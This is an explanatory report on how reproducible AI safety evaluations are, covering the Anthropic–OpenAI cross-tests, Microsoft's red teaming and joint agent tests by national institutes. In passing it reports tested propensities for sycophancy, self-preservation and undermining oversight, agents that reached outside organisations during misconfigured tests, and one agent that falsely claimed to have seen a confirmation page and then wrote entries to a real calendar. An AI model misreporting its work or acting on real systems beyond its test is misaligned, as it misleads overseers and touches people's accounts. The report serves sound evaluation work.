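In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published their findings on the same day in August. Each company ran its own internal tests (OpenAI, 2025). *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which looked for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help people misuse the model, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight.

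OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models, so each company's models were examined by an outside team whose tests differed from the company's own and missed different problems. This didn't test reproducibility, because the companies didn't run the same test and compare the results. To do that, OpenAI could have also run Anthropic's tests on its own models, with the same settings, so that readers could compare the two sets of scores.

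Access was another obstacle. Bowman and colleagues ran their tests with some safeguards outside the model, such as output filters, switched off. This makes it easier to study the model's own behaviour, but an independent team with only the access customers have would be testing a different system under the same name.

The results for OpenAI's o4-mini show why the kind of test matters. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) lists it among the models that were more willing to cooperate with misuse, while ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) lists it among the reasoning models that resisted jailbreaks. These findings are compatible because a model may be good at resisting attempts to get around its refusals and still agree to some harmful requests it should have refused.

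According to ETCentric, OpenAI said the tests were primarily meant to understand "model propensities for harmful action". A propensity is what a model tends to do in a staged situation. The results therefore don't directly measure how often customers would see such behaviour, and they are a poor basis for ranking the two companies.

### What Microsoft reuses

Large companies also have several teams testing many systems, but outsiders usually know only what the companies choose to publish. Microsoft's January 2025 account of red teaming more than 100 of its own products is the best-known example. It consists of lessons and case studies, not repeated measurements.

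Microsoft says its red team describes findings from different products using the same set of terms: the system under attack, the person using it, the techniques, the weakness that made the attack possible and the resulting harm. That person can be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure. The team also reuses the PyRIT software for automated attacks. Shared terms and software make it easier to sort findings from different products, but they don't show that two Microsoft teams would find the same problems in one product.

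Microsoft says some red-teaming work still needs people. Testers need specialist knowledge to judge an answer about medicine, for example, and knowledge of a language and culture to recognise harm in it. They also need emotional judgement to assess how a chatbot responds to someone in distress. Another team would find these parts of the work hardest to copy. Microsoft also treats red teaming as separate from safety benchmarking.

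In July 2026, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft's own account, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026), describes the alliance as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts that helps identify new risks and improve testing. Outside partners could supply knowledge that Microsoft's staff lack. They could also provide evidence on reproducibility if Microsoft had two of them test the same system separately and published both results.

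### When teams share a fault

The joint exercises support sharing software, criteria and judges. But teams that share these also share their faults, so their results can agree because they are wrong in the same way.

Seah and colleagues found a simple example in Intercode. The instructions for one puzzle told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". They attribute 4 failures in 10 attempts to this mistake. Any team that used the same version of the benchmark would have had the same problem, so finding it required reading the transcripts rather than comparing the teams' scores.

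In another puzzle, both agents failed all ten attempts. In the transcript the institutes examined, the agent couldn't reach a website to download a file, although the file opened normally in a browser. The result was repeatable, but it seems to reflect a problem with the test environment rather than the agents' ability. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Some of these puzzles could still be solved by other means, so the errors don't explain every failure.

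The same risk applies to judges. Singapore and Korea built separate pipelines but used the same model in both to judge the runs and play the user. If that model failed to detect a certain kind of leak, both institutes would have missed it. Their human checks make this less likely, but those checks covered only a tenth of the runs.

Giving agents internet access would fix the download problem but could create a much worse one, because an agent may attack a real system when its instructions refer to an imaginary one. In 2026, models from several developers reached outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The cases at Meta and Google both involved the contractor Irregular, though this doesn't prove that they had the same cause. Teams can share a supplier just as they can share a judge or a benchmark, and a contractor could copy the same faulty network setting into every client's environment.

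Such a fault also makes results harder to compare. If one team's agent is confined to a test network and another's can reach the internet, the second agent has more tools and information and may attack the wrong target, so the two success rates come from different tests.

Singapore and Korea reduced the risk of tests affecting the outside world by running most of their tools on local copies with invented data. However, their Slack tool posted to a real workspace, where users could see the messages. In one flight-booking run, the agent falsely claimed to have seen a confirmation page, then added two flights to a real Google calendar. The entries were harmless, but they show that an agent's mistake in a simulated task can change a real account.

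A test environment should contain local copies of every file the agent needs and have no network connection to anything outside it. Each team can check the isolation before a run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirming that the attempt fails. The check is quick, and teams should do it themselves even if a contractor built the environment, because the contractor may have made the same mistake for every team.

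### Limits of the joint tests

Only a handful of these exercises exist, and the participants volunteered. Government institutes with specialist staff, or companies willing to let a rival examine their models, may document their work better than a typical testing team. So their results could make reproducibility look easier than it is for a business that hires two security firms.

Disclosure is also incomplete. The 2024 maths test names its model, but Baek and colleagues and Seah and colleagues identify theirs only by letters. People outside the institutes can study the methods and tables but can't rerun the tests on the same models. Anonymity does keep attention on the methods. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) likewise presents the agent exercise as an effort to build better, shared ways to test.

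The teams were rarely independent of each other either. In 2024, technical staff from the three institutes met every week, and they corrected the maths scores after comparing code. The comparison was a good way to find the fault, but the corrected scores can't show how well the teams would have agreed without help. The original scores are better evidence of that.

A stronger design would be a blind rerun, in which a second team receives everything it needs to repeat the test but not the first team's results. Both teams would fix their scoring rules in advance and submit their verdicts before seeing each other's. Participants in the 2024 exercise discussed parts of this design, including registering experiments beforehand and agreeing on how to report negative results. None of the joint exercises described here is reported to have included a blind rerun of an attack test.
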